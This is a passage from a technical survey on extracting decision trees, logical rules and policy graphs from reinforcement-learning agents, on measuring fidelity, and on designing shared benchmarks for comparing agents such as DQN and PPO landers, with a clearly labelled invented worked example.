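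Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. That's convincing for Pong, where the shortcut is known, but a fall in score doesn't always mean that an agent learned the wrong goal. One variation of Space Invaders shifts the shields by one to three pixels. An agent that does badly there may handle unfamiliar images poorly, which Langosco and colleagues would call a failure of capability. Testing a specific prediction is more informative than measuring the score. If a Pong agent follows the opponent, its paddle should stay near the opponent's height when the opponent is frozen, even as the ball goes past.

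A tester also needs the list of objects, which Delfosse and colleagues got from OCAtari, a version of the Atari games that reads object positions from the game's memory. Few environments outside games offer this, and detecting objects from images adds errors. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, extracted rules from agents that used a learned detector. In Pong the best rules scored 14.4 with the detector and 15.0 with exact positions, but in Boxing they scored 51.8 and 91.2. When detection is that poor, a tester might blame the policy for the detector's mistakes.

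### Recent work on flawed agents

Some recent studies come close to testing extraction on agents with known flaws. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, which trains a small decision tree directly for reward. Its case study, repeated in a later thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), examines an agent that has to reach a goal without touching lava. Reading the tree suggested that the agent would fail if the layout changed. When the goal and the lava moved, the agent did get stuck, as did neural-network agents trained on the same task.

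The case study shows that a person can spot this kind of flaw in a readable policy. But the tree was the agent itself, not a copy extracted from another policy, so the case study can't show whether the flaw would survive extraction. The thesis argues that extracted trees often lose a lot of information, which is a reason to test this.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies another part of such a test. It covers agents from more than 100 training set-ups and tests each in more than 250 environments unlike those it trained in. It aims to predict how an agent will behave in new environments from its training alone. Agents with such detailed records would make good source policies, because anyone could compare an extracted policy's predictions with the agent's recorded behaviour.

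Pong would suit a first experiment. Delfosse and colleagues found that an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent. One could train two networks on the same list of objects, one with that reward and one without, and use the lazy opponent to confirm that they behave differently. Someone who didn't know which network was which would then extract a tree from each, using only states from normal Pong. If both trees split on the opponent's position, the extraction has failed the check, however high its fidelity. One could then add states with the lazy opponent to the data, labelled with each network's actions, and see whether the new trees differ.

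## Comparing agents through their extracted rules

The experiment on the two Pong networks would produce two trees. If the trees differ, the networks may differ, or one tree may be a bad copy of its network. Two trees can also look different and still choose the same action in every state. A researcher who compares agents through their copies therefore has to decide what to compare and estimate how much the copies' errors could distort the result.

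### Actions, behaviours and whole policies

A comparison can cover one action in one state, everything two policies do, or something in between, such as a habit of braking late. People usually call such a habit a "behaviour", but *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) found no formal definition of the term in research on explainable reinforcement learning. In three surveys of the field, it counted 105 papers that explain actions and 192 that explain whole policies. None of their methods let a user specify a behaviour and ask why the agent has it.

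One of their examples is a music service that plays the same song for 10% of queries. Each recommendation may be fine by itself, so explaining any one of them would miss the fault.

They define a behaviour measure as any function $m$ that takes a policy and returns a number, with larger numbers for stronger behaviour. Their examples average over a fixed set of observations. For a driving agent, tailgating could be

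$$m(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\big[1-\pi(\text{slow down}\mid o)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}$ contains only observations with another car close ahead. An agent that slows down with 90% probability in these observations scores 0.1, and one that does so with 30% probability scores 0.7. Both agents face the same observations, so the difference must come from their policies.

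Choosing the observations is the hard part. An agent that always keeps its distance may never have met a car close ahead in training, so it may not have learned to act sensibly there. It could get a high tailgating score without ever tailgating. A measure of overtaking that uses gaps of 20 metres could miss an agent that pulls out at 10 metres. It would help to report how often each agent reaches the chosen observations when it drives by itself.

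### How far two copies can mislead

A simple way to compare whole policies is to measure the share of states in which they choose different actions. Let $D_d(A,B)$ be this share for agents $A$ and $B$ when the states come from a distribution $d$. A copy's extraction error is this share for the copy and its source, which equals 1 minus the copy's fidelity. Let $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ be the copies of $A$ and $B$, with errors $e_A = D_d(A,\hat A)$ and $e_B = D_d(B,\hat B)$.

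In any state where both copies match their agents, the copies differ exactly when the agents do. The copies can therefore mislead only in states where at least one of them is wrong, and these make up a share of at most $e_A+e_B$. It follows that

$$\big|D_d(A,B)-D_d(\hat A,\hat B)\big|\le e_A+e_B.$$

If two copies have errors of 5% and 8% and differ from each other on 20% of states, the agents themselves could differ on anywhere from 7% to 33% of states. The figure is 7% if every error creates a difference that the agents don't have, and 33% if every error hides a difference between the agents.

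All these figures must be measured on the same states. Suppose $d$ is an even mixture of the two agents' own states. If A's copy is wrong in 5% of A's states and 40% of B's, its error on the mixture is 22.5%. If B's copy is wrong in 8% of B's states and 30% of A's, its error is 19%. If the copies differ on 20% of the mixture, the agents themselves could differ on anywhere from 0% to 61.5% of it.

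A researcher who still has both networks can avoid this uncertainty by querying them directly in the same states and counting how often they disagree. The copies are still useful for describing the difference, and the count can be used to check them. If the networks disagree on 25% of states and their trees on only 3%, the trees leave out most of the difference between the agents.

For a single behaviour, the errors have to be measured on the observations that involve that behaviour. If situations with a car close ahead make up 2% of $d$, a copy with an overall error of 5% could be wrong in every one of them.

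### Learning rules from recorded actions

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, compare agents through short sets of logical rules. Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that searches for rules to fit a set of examples. They use a program called ILASP, in these steps:

1. Choose the facts that the rules may mention. For a warehouse robot, these include what it is carrying and the direction and distance of any requested shelf nearby.
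2. Record the trained agent and translate each observation into these facts.
3. Turn each step into an example, in which the facts must lead to the action that the agent took and to no other.
4. Search for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

In the warehouse task, two robots fetch requested shelves and earn a reward for each delivery. Under one learned rule, a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Under another, it turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point is to the east.

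To see how well the rules fit, Veronese and colleagues calculate an activation rate for each action. If $H(s)$ is the set of actions that the rules give in state $s$, the rate for action $a$ is

$$\alpha(a)=\frac{\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{a_t=a\ \text{and}\ a\in H(s_t)\}}{\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{a_t=a\}}.$$

If a robot loads a shelf 40 times and the rules give "load" on 30 of those occasions, the rate is 75%. The formula doesn't count the times when the rules give "load" and the robot does something else, so a rule to load in every state would score 100%. The rate should therefore be reported with the share of the rules' "load" answers that matched the robot's action.

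In the warehouse, the rate for the whole set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The paper defines this rate as the sum of the rates for the separate actions. With four actions, that sum could reach 400%, so the reported figures may be averages. Either way, the rules probably miss most of what the robots do.

Most of the improvement came from loading, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues point out that a robot can replace one right turn with three left turns but has no substitute for loading. When the researchers checked the rules from the small warehouse against recordings from harder versions, the rates generally fell, particularly on a larger grid, but the loading rate stayed high.

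### Similar robots and dissimilar teammates

To compare two agents, Veronese and colleagues give both sets of rules the same facts and calculate a semantic distance:

$$\delta(s;H_1,H_2)=1-\frac{|H_1(s)\cap H_2(s)|}{|H_1(s)\cup H_2(s)|}.$$

If one set of rules gives "forward" in a state and the other gives "forward" and "left", they share one action out of two, so the distance in that state is 0.5. The overall distance is the average over many states. A separate syntactic distance compares the conditions of the rules. It treats "a shelf within two cells" and "a shelf within three cells" as completely different, even if the two rules nearly always lead to the same action.

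The formula for semantic distance is undefined where neither set of rules gives an action, because it then divides zero by zero. Suppose that, out of 100 states, both sets give "load" in 10, only one set does in another 10, and neither does in the remaining 80. Leaving out the 80 states gives a distance of 50% for loading, while counting them as agreement gives 10%. With activation rates this low, states where neither set gives an action could be common.

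The semantic distance between the two warehouse robots shrank during training for every action except turning right, while the syntactic distance did not fall significantly. Veronese and colleagues conclude that the robots' policies became more alike. But the rules also fitted the robots better as training went on, and more accurate rules for two similar robots would be closer to each other even if the robots had been equally alike throughout.

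The error bound can't settle the question. A version of it holds for semantic distance if we treat an agent's action as a one-member set. The distance between rules and agent is then 1 in any state where the rules don't give the agent's action. If the rules give that action in only 30% of states, each copy's error is at least 70%. The two errors add up to at least 140%, and distance can't exceed 100%, so the distance between the rules puts no limit on the distance between the robots. Querying both networks on the same observations would be a much better test.

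The other main task, Simple Adversary, has two defenders and an opponent. The defenders know which of two landmarks is the goal, but the opponent doesn't. The defenders try to stay near the goal while keeping the opponent away. As expected, the defenders' rules were far from the opponent's. But the two defenders' rules were almost as far from each other, although both had trained for the same task.

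Veronese and colleagues think the defenders probably developed complementary roles, such as each covering a different landmark. That's plausible, but unstable extraction could produce the same result. A simple control would be to record one defender twice, extract rules from each recording and measure the distance between them. If that distance is also large, the extraction accounts for much of the difference between the defenders.

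Comparing the defenders with the opponent is also difficult because the same labels refer to different things for each side. For a defender, "agent 0" is the opponent and "landmark 0" is the goal. For the opponent, "agent 0" is a defender, and the opponent can't tell which landmark is the goal. This difference in labels may account for part of the distance between the two sides' rules.

Even if the distance between the defenders' rules is real, it shows only that the defenders act differently. Two agents can pursue the same goal by dividing the work, so different rules aren't evidence of different goals.

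### Choosing the vocabulary

In *MARLeME*, Kazhdan, Shams and Liò (2020) keep the vocabulary the same by using the same list of candidate rules for every agent. Their extraction algorithm only has to work out from each agent's recorded actions how highly that agent ranks the rules. They applied the algorithm to a simulated football game in which three "takers" try to win the ball from four "keepers".

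The top-ranked rule for all three takers was to tackle the ball if they were closest to the player holding it. Their next four rules differed. Taker 1 mostly marked keepers 2 and 3, taker 2 marked keeper 3, and taker 3 marked keeper 4. Evidence like this would support Veronese's explanation of the two defenders. However, a strategy missing from the list can't appear in any agent's ranking.

The choice of facts can also make a copy fail, as it did in a study of policy graphs. A policy graph groups states that share the same facts into one node, then records how often the agent takes each action there and where it ends up. In 2017, Hayes and Shah proposed using such graphs to explain agents and compared the explanations with those of human experts. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao wanted a check that didn't depend on experts, so in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based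 on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (2021) they built an agent that looks up its current node and takes the most frequent action there.

On cart-pole, the first version of this agent often dropped the pole or ran off the track. Its ten facts covered a pole that was falling, recovering or upright, but omitted a pole that leaned steadily while the cart moved. Reading the explanations had not revealed this omission. The agent worked after the researchers added two facts for a steady lean to the left or right.

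They then trained 105 DQN agents for different lengths of time and built a graph from each. They also tried policies that switched at random between two ways of choosing each action:

| How the policy chooses each action | Runs that lasted all 200 steps |
| --- | --- |
| DQN source | 78.65% |
| Graph | 78.16% |
| Source or graph, at random | 72.95% |
| Source or random action, at random | 5.54% |
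| Random action | 0.00% |

In the mixed policies, replacing about half of the source's actions with random ones ruined its performance, while replacing them with the graph's actions lowered it by less than six percentage points. The graph's actions are therefore at least compatible with the source's.

The graphs don't behave the same as their sources, though. From identical starting conditions, the correlation between how far the cart moved under the source and under the graph was only 0.26. The success rates were nearly equal overall, but the gap varied between agents. Graphs of agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps beat their sources, so graphs of agents trained for longer must have done worse than theirs on average.

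Climent and colleagues chose not to compare the two policies action by action, because the graph's coarse facts make frequent deviations inevitable. But the error bound requires a count of those deviations, and without it, comparing two of these graphs can't show how much two agents differ.

### Comparing agents without copying them

Another approach is to record the same quantities from every agent and compare the records. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) presents a toolkit for this that covers four families of algorithm: those that learn a policy directly, learn values, learn a model of the environment, or predict a range of possible returns. The toolkit scores every moment of a run between −1 and 1 on up to seven dimensions, including the agent's confidence and how risky and how familiar its situation is.

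Each algorithm supplies only some of the necessary data. Any agent can supply the observation, the action and the reward. But the toolkit measures familiarity by how much the predictions of several learned models of the environment differ, and only one of the three agents in the study had such models.

Even when two agents have a score for the same dimension, the scores may not be comparable. For an agent with Q-values, the paper recommends measuring riskiness as the gap between the best and worst actions. For an agent with only action probabilities, it uses the gap between the two most probable actions. For example, a lander might have two good actions, with probabilities of 50% and 49%, and a third, with a probability of 1%, that causes a crash. The gap between the top two probabilities is 0.01, which gives a riskiness of −0.98, close to the minimum. But the gap between the best and worst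 Q-values would be very large because of the crash.

The value score has a similar problem. The toolkit rescales it so that the best moment in an agent's own runs scores 1 and the worst scores −1, so a poor lander's best moment gets the same score as an excellent lander's. The three agents in the study also played different games, so the differences between their profiles reflect the games as well as the agents.

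The scores seem more useful for finding behaviours within one agent. Sequeira and Gervasio grouped 1,000 runs of a Breakout agent by their average scores alone. In one group of 70 runs, the agent always cleared both sides of the wall and bounced the ball along the top. They didn't have to define this behaviour in advance, as they would have with a behaviour measure.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They trained agents with the same network architecture on four Atari games, using four algorithms: PPO, DQN, A2C (an actor-critic algorithm) and QR-DQN (a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns).

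The researchers produced importance maps for a fixed set of labelled screens and added up the importance of the pixels in each object to get a profile of how much each object contributed to the network's output. They repeated this throughout training. Since the screens stayed the same, any change in the profile had to come from the network.

In Breakout, all four kinds of agent soon gave more weight to the ball and their own paddle and less to the bricks. Later, the bricks' share of the weight rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. Scores alone would not have shown this difference, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points, like A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

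Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}.$$

The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, with $\Delta r$ close to −1, while the A2C and PPO agents were almost unaffected. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of these agents. These results support the importance maps with evidence from the agents' actions, which many studies of such maps lack.

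The profiles also differed between algorithms in the other three games. On a scale from 0 (no separation between the algorithms) to 1 (complete separation), the four games scored from 0.80 to 0.93. Three other ways of computing importance gave similar results.

The study shows less about the algorithms, because each had its own training settings. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a store of past experience. Beylier and colleagues found that this store partly explains the attention to bricks, so a different store might give a different profile. As with other importance scores, agents with identical profiles could still act differently.

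### Putting Q-values and probabilities on one scale

A DQN agent gives a Q-value for each action and a PPO agent gives a probability, so comparing how strongly they prefer an action requires converting one to the other. VIPER treats log-probabilities as Q-values when an agent has no Q-values. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) converts Q-values to probabilities.

Their method, SPOT, builds a tree of what an agent might do next. It draws a number of actions from the policy in the current state, counts how often each comes up, and simulates the result of each one. It then repeats this from the new states. In their case study it drew 100 actions at each point and looked three steps ahead. To draw actions from an agent with Q-values, it first applies a softmax:

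$$\pi(a_i\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{Q(s,a_j)}}.$$

The probabilities depend on the differences between Q-values, and so on the units of the reward. Dividing every reward by 100 divides the Q-values by 100 but leaves the best action in each state unchanged. For the two lander states from the section on VIPER, the softmax gives:

| State | Q-values | Probability of better action | Q-values divided by 100 | Probability of better action |
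| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High above the pad | 10 and 9.8 | 55% | 0.1 and 0.098 | 50% |
| Just above the ground | 10 and −50 | almost 100% | 0.1 and −0.5 | 65% |

Two DQN agents that always act identically could therefore look very different, with one seeming decisive near the ground and the other hesitant. Neither would hesitate, because a trained DQN agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. Even with the original rewards, about 45 of SPOT's 100 samples high above the pad would be of an action that the agent never takes there.

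Gozlan and Goldman prove that as the probabilities of $k$ actions become equal, the chance that SPOT's most frequent action differs from the policy's most probable one approaches $(k-1)/k$, or 75% for the lander's four actions. They present this as a property of uncertain policies, but small reward units could have the same effect on a deterministic agent. Their case study, a traffic-light controller, used a PPO agent, so it didn't test the conversion.

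A researcher could divide the Q-values by a constant, usually called a temperature, before applying the softmax. A separate temperature for each agent could cancel out differences in reward units, but it would also let the researcher decide how certain each agent appears, so the temperatures would have to come from a rule fixed in advance. For comparing what the agents do, it is safer to use a DQN agent's highest-valued action and a PPO agent's most probable action, provided the PPO agent also takes its most probable action when it runs.

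## What a common setting would have to contain

Before comparing a DQN agent with a PPO agent, a researcher has to choose the states, the measures, and the rule that turns each network's output into an action. There is no accepted standard for these choices. Milani and colleagues asked for shared benchmarks in 2022 and proposed two types.

### Two types of benchmark

A type-based benchmark compares explanations of one kind, such as decision trees, in the same environments and with the same measures. An objective-based benchmark sets a task and accepts any kind of explanation. For Lunar Lander, a type-based benchmark could test which method extracts the best tree with 32 leaves. An objective-based one could compare how well trees, importance scores and recorded episodes help a person predict when the craft will crash.

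Milani and colleagues hold that both types need human participants. Only 12 of the 49 papers in their survey included a user study, and they warn that an explanation believed to be useful may not be. They knew of one benchmark with a principled method of human evaluation, but it was about tasks whose rewards are hard to define, not explanations.

They also want type-based benchmarks to include simple tasks, such as cart-pole, whose best policy fits the chosen class. If an extracted tree does badly on a task that may have no good tree, nobody can tell whether the method or the policy class caused the failure. For small problems, extracted trees could be compared with the optimal trees that Vos and Verwer computed.

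This condition suits people who want a replacement for the source policy. It isn't enough for people who want a description of it, because even if some excellent policy fits in a small tree, the source may be an equally good policy that doesn't. One solution would be to write a small tree by hand, train a network to copy it, and use the network as the source. An extraction method should then recover a tree that acts the same way. Such a network may be easier to copy than one trained for reward, so it should be used alongside ordinary agents.

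The bsuite collection, released in 2019, contains small experiments on core abilities of learning algorithms, such as exploration and memory, and automates their evaluation. Each experiment trains an agent from scratch and uses its score as evidence about the algorithm, so the trained network is not needed afterward. In a setting for extraction and testing, however, the trained network is the object of study, so others must be able to obtain exactly the same one.

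### Published agents, with seeds and checkpoints

Training depends on chance, through the network's initial weights and the states the agent encounters. A random seed fixes those chance events, and a different seed can produce a different policy. A common setting therefore needs several agents per algorithm, each trained with a different seed.

A setting for comparing algorithms needs agents trained from many seeds with each algorithm. Kohler and colleagues repeated each extraction up to 50 times per classic-control task, but always from the same stored networks, so their repetitions show how much extraction varies but not how much training does. Betten and colleagues trained many agents per game, but only with PPO.

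Checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, show when a habit appeared. Veronese and colleagues extracted rules at several points in training. Checkpoints also let a researcher compare agents with matching returns, such as a PPO agent after 600,000 steps and a DQN agent after 900,000.

A common setting would also have to specify when training ends. Xiong and colleagues trained their Lunar Lander agent until its average score over the latest 100 episodes passed 220 points. A collection built with that rule would contain no agents that failed to learn, while one built by training each agent for a fixed number of steps might contain several. Both rules are reasonable, but they suit different questions about an algorithm.

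### Editable environments and a stated level of access

Testers need environments they can edit, but they also need to know which environment they started from. In *Gymnasium*, an environment gets a new version number whenever a change alters its behaviour. This convention covers changes by the library's maintainers, but not those by a tester who sets gravity to −12 and keeps the same environment name. The record of a test should therefore list the version and every edit.

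Methods also differ in how much of the agent they need to see:

| Access to the agent | Example of a method that can use it |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded actions only | Learning logical rules |
| The action in any state the researcher chooses | DAgger |
| Probabilities or Q-values in any state | VIPER |
| Weights and gradients | The fast gradient sign method |

A method may do better just because it has more access, so researchers should report each method's level of access and compare methods at the same level. The type of agent also limits access, since PPO agents have no Q-values, which VIPER uses. If one tree is extracted from a DQN agent with VIPER and another from a PPO agent with DAgger, a difference between the trees could come from the agents or from the extraction methods. Using DAgger for both avoids this problem but ignores the DQN agent's Q-values.

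### Budgets, states and measures

With a fixed budget, a method can't win merely by using more data. The budget should include both queries to the source and steps in the environment, because some methods can use more of one to reduce the other. For example, a researcher without Q-values could estimate them by trying each of the lander's four actions and letting the source finish the episode. If the rest of the episode lasts 300 steps, this takes about 1,200 queries per state. A budget of 100,000 queries would cover only 83 states, and each estimate would come from a single run.

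The states used to score a copy must be separate from those used to fit it. Assigning whole episodes to one set or the other is safer than splitting the recorded states at random. Consecutive states in a landing are nearly identical, so a random split could put almost the same state in both sets.

A common setting should have separate results for fidelity, return and readability. Combining them into one score would require deciding, for example, how many points of return one leaf of a decision tree is worth, and people who want a controller would decide differently from people who want a description. Fidelity needs separate figures for the states the source policy visits and the states the copy visits, and readability needs a test with readers.

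Test cases need the same separation as states, so the agents being compared should not be used to select them, and some cases should stay private.

### Runs that other people can check

Someone who reads that an agent averaged 238 points usually has to trust the figure. Retraining the agent may not confirm it, since the same code can produce a different network on another machine. *Exploring the synergies between transfer in reinforcement learning and procedural content generation* (Müller-Brockhausen, 2025) proposes a less demanding check that doesn't involve retraining.

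The proposal uses minimal traces, which store only the environment's initial configuration, including its random seed, and the sequence of actions, whereas ordinary traces store every state, action and reward. For cart-pole, the configuration has ten values, including gravity, the length of the pole and the seed. If the environment is deterministic once the seed is fixed, replaying the actions recreates all the states and rewards. Some video games already check leaderboard entries this way.

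Müller-Brockhausen trained PPO for a million steps in each of 11 environments and compared the two kinds of trace. These are some of the results:

| Environment | Full trace | Minimal trace | Replay time as a share of training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, from images | 94,642 MB | 7.5 MB | 6.0% |
| Breakout, from the game's memory | 758 MB | 8.3 MB | 22.4% |
| Cart-pole | 452 MB | 8.5 MB | 0.7% |
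| Two-legged walker | 531 MB | 182 MB | 0.7% |

The saving is largest when observations are big and actions are small. In Pong, an image is about 100,000 bytes and an action is a single number, while the walker's action is several decimal numbers.

Rounding errors made five of the walker's 100 replays differ from the original run, while the other environments had no failures. Lunar Lander was not among the 11 environments, but it uses the same physics engine as the walker, so it would need its own replay test. Storing the final return with each trace would reveal most failed replays.

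A replay proves that a sequence of actions earns a certain return, but not that the agent chose those actions. Müller-Brockhausen acknowledges that a person or a hand-written program could have produced them. Publishing the network would largely solve this problem, because a checker could replay the run and see whether the network gives the recorded action in each state. This is simplest if the agent always takes its most probable or highest-valued action. If it samples its actions instead, the trace would also need to include the agent's random seed.

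### What the seven cases supply

None of the seven cases covers everything a common setting would need. The table lists each one's main contribution and the main difficulty in combining it with the others.

| Case | What it supplies | Where it conflicts with the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VIPER | An extraction method that takes account of costly mistakes | It needs Q-values, which PPO agents lack |
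| Kohler and colleagues | Public agents, fixed budgets, common scales for return and readability | They report no fidelity, which a description needs |
| Xiong and colleagues | Stored agents together with stored states | "Fidelity" refers to importance scores, not to agreement between policies |
| Gross and colleagues | Editable environments, logs, tests with or without access to the network | Users set their own budgets and failure criteria |
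| Betten and colleagues | Repeatable test cases and separate policies for selecting them | Hard cases can't estimate how often an agent fails in normal use |
| Agents with a known wrong goal | A right answer to check extraction against | Many work from images, while readable trees need named quantities |
| Veronese and colleagues | Rules from recorded actions alone, at several points in training | The rules may give no action in a state, and people must choose the vocabulary |

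Most of these conflicts only require separate results or clearer labels, but the conflict over vocabulary is harder to resolve. A tree for Lunar Lander can use the eight numbers that the network receives, but a logical rule may need a fact such as "descending too fast", and someone has to choose the threshold. Two teams with different thresholds could extract different rules from the same agent. A common setting would have to include definitions of such facts along with the agents.

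### A DQN and a PPO agent on Lunar Lander

To find out whether DQN and PPO produce landers that act differently, a researcher has to compare more than one agent from each, because two agents trained with DQN may also act differently. The design below and all its results are invented.

1. Train ten agents with each algorithm, using seeds 1 to 10, published settings and a million steps per agent. Save a checkpoint every 100,000 steps. Use the last one for the comparison, even if the agent never learned to land.
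2. Make each DQN agent take its highest-valued action and each PPO agent its most probable one. Run each agent for 100 episodes and record minimal traces.
3. Run fresh episodes and draw 1,000 states from each agent's, which gives a shared pool of 20,000 states.
4. Query all 20 networks in every state of the pool, and count how often each pair of agents disagrees.
5. Extract five trees from each network with DAgger, with at most 32 leaves per tree and 50,000 queries per extraction.
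6. Score every tree on its source's states, on its own states and on the pool, using episodes that played no part in fitting.
7. Run the 20 networks on 500 test cases selected by ten other agents, five from each algorithm.

The 20 networks form 190 pairs: 45 pairs of DQN agents, 45 pairs of PPO agents and 100 mixed pairs. The average rates of disagreement on the pool are as follows:

| Pair | Networks disagree | Their trees disagree |
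| --- | --- | --- |
| Same network, extracted twice | 0% | 10% |
| Two DQN agents | 24% | 27% |
| Two PPO agents | 18% | 22% |
| One DQN and one PPO agent | 31% | 33% |

The first row shows how much the extraction itself varies. If two trees from the same network differed by 27%, differences between trees from different DQN agents would be weak evidence that the agents themselves differ.

### Telling algorithms from seeds

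The figure of 31% for mixed pairs is hard to interpret by itself, since agents trained with the same algorithm also disagree. A better measure is how far it exceeds the average disagreement within the algorithms:

$$\Delta=\bar D_{\text{DQN,PPO}}-\tfrac12\big(\bar D_{\text{DQN,DQN}}+\bar D_{\text{PPO,PPO}}\big).$$

For the networks this is $31-\tfrac12(24+18)=10$ percentage points.

To see what $\Delta$ measures, take a single state. Let $p_a$ be the probability that a newly trained DQN agent chooses action $a$ there, and $q_a$ the same for PPO. Two DQN agents disagree with probability $1-\sum_a p_a^2$, two PPO agents with probability $1-\sum_a q_a^2$, and a mixed pair with probability $1-\sum_a p_aq_a$. The expected excess is therefore

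$$\tfrac12\sum_a (p_a-q_a)^2.$$

The excess disagreement between two algorithms in a given state is zero only if, for each action, the share of agents that choose it is the same for both algorithms. Suppose that 80% of DQN agents and 30% of PPO agents would fire the main engine, and the rest would do nothing. A DQN agent and a PPO agent picked at random would disagree 62% of the time, compared with 32% for two DQN agents and 42% for two PPO agents. The average for the two same-algorithm pairs is 37%, so the excess is 25 percentage points.

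With only ten agents per algorithm, some excess could arise by chance. To check, the researcher ignores the labels, splits the 20 agents at random into two groups of ten, and calculates $\Delta$ again. A random sample of a few thousand of the 92,378 possible splits is enough. If only 0.2% of them give an excess of 10 points or more, seeds alone are unlikely to explain the result.

This check also shows how many agents a comparison needs. With one agent per algorithm, there are no pairs within an algorithm, so $\Delta$ is undefined. Three agents per algorithm allow ten splits, so the most extreme result would come up by chance one time in ten. Four is the smallest number per algorithm that can bring this probability below 5%, because it allows 35 splits.

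Return needs the same care. Suppose the DQN agents average 212 points with a standard deviation of 40 between agents, and the PPO agents average 238 with a standard deviation of 25. Treating each agent as one observation gives the difference of 26 points a standard error of

$$\sqrt{40^2/10+25^2/10}\approx 15,$$

which leaves the result uncertain. A careless analyst might instead pool the 1,000 episodes from each algorithm. If single episodes have a standard deviation of 90 points, the standard error falls to about 4 and the difference looks decisive. But 100 episodes from one agent say little about what another seed would have produced.

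### From the trees to the final report

The disagreement between networks shows that the two groups act differently, and the trees can suggest how. In this invented case, most PPO trees fire the main engine while the craft is still high, and most DQN trees wait. Since the trees contain errors, the researcher checks this pattern in the networks themselves by measuring how often each agent fires the main engine when its height is above 0.5 and it is falling faster than a set speed.

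The researcher found this pattern in the same 20 agents, so they can't provide an independent test of it. The researcher trains four more agents with each algorithm and predicts that the PPO agents will brake early more often than the DQN agents. If the algorithm made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance of all four new PPO agents braking early more often than all four new DQN agents.

The final report could then contain this table, still with invented numbers:

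| Measure | DQN | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average return of the networks | 212 | 238 |
| Average return of the trees | 188 | 221 |
| Fidelity on the source's states | 95% | 96% |
| Fidelity on the tree's own states | 86% | 90% |
| Fidelity on the shared pool | 91% | 93% |
| Readers' correct predictions of the network's action | 78% | 81% |
| Networks' failures on the held-out cases | 34% | 29% |
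| Range of failure rates between agents | 18–47% | 15–41% |

The researcher could report that the two groups act differently and, if the prediction held, that PPO agents tend to brake earlier. The evidence on return and failures is too weak to say which group is better, and the failure rates apply only to deliberately hard cases.

Even the positive result applies only to two training recipes, each made up of an algorithm, its settings, a network size and a number of steps. Changing the settings could remove the difference between them. The report should therefore come with the training code and settings, all the checkpoints, the trees, the pool of states, the test cases and the minimal traces. Another team could then add ten agents with new settings without repeating the original training.

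### Language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, including some that act as agents with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Published attempts to extract a readable policy from such an agent are hard to find, and none of the extraction studies described above covers one.

The closest thing is a set of proposals in *200 COP in MI*, part of a series on concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. One is to train a second network to copy the outputs of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, work out how the copy functions, and look for the same mechanisms in the original. The copy might be cleaner, because the original could contain leftovers from early training that it no longer uses. The post calls this a guess and reports no experiment.

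*200 COP in MI* suggests studying a language model trained on human feedback, or the separate reward model that scores its answers. It also suggests starting with a toy model of one or two layers and using a larger language model in place of human raters. These projects would examine the network's internal parts but would not produce a rule that a person could follow by hand.

The methods in the seven cases don't transfer easily to language models. A language model chooses its next piece of text from tens of thousands of options, while the lander has only four actions. The model's state is all the text so far, rather than a short list of quantities that a decision tree could test. Each query also takes far more compute than a query to a small network, so running DAgger with 50,000 queries could require a lot of compute.

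A coarser description might be feasible. Suppose a coding agent can search, read a file, edit a file, run the tests or stop. A researcher could record which tool it chooses at each step, along with a few facts such as whether the last test run failed and whether the agent has edited anything since. A decision tree fitted to these records might show that the agent stops after an edit without rerunning the tests, which the researcher could then check on new tasks. But the tree would not describe the content of the edits, so two agents with the same tree could write very different code.

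Minimal traces would also have to store every response from outside, because a website may return a different page tomorrow. Few teams could afford to train ten large language models with each of two algorithms. With one model from each, a researcher could measure how the two agents differ but couldn't tell whether the algorithm or the seed caused the difference.
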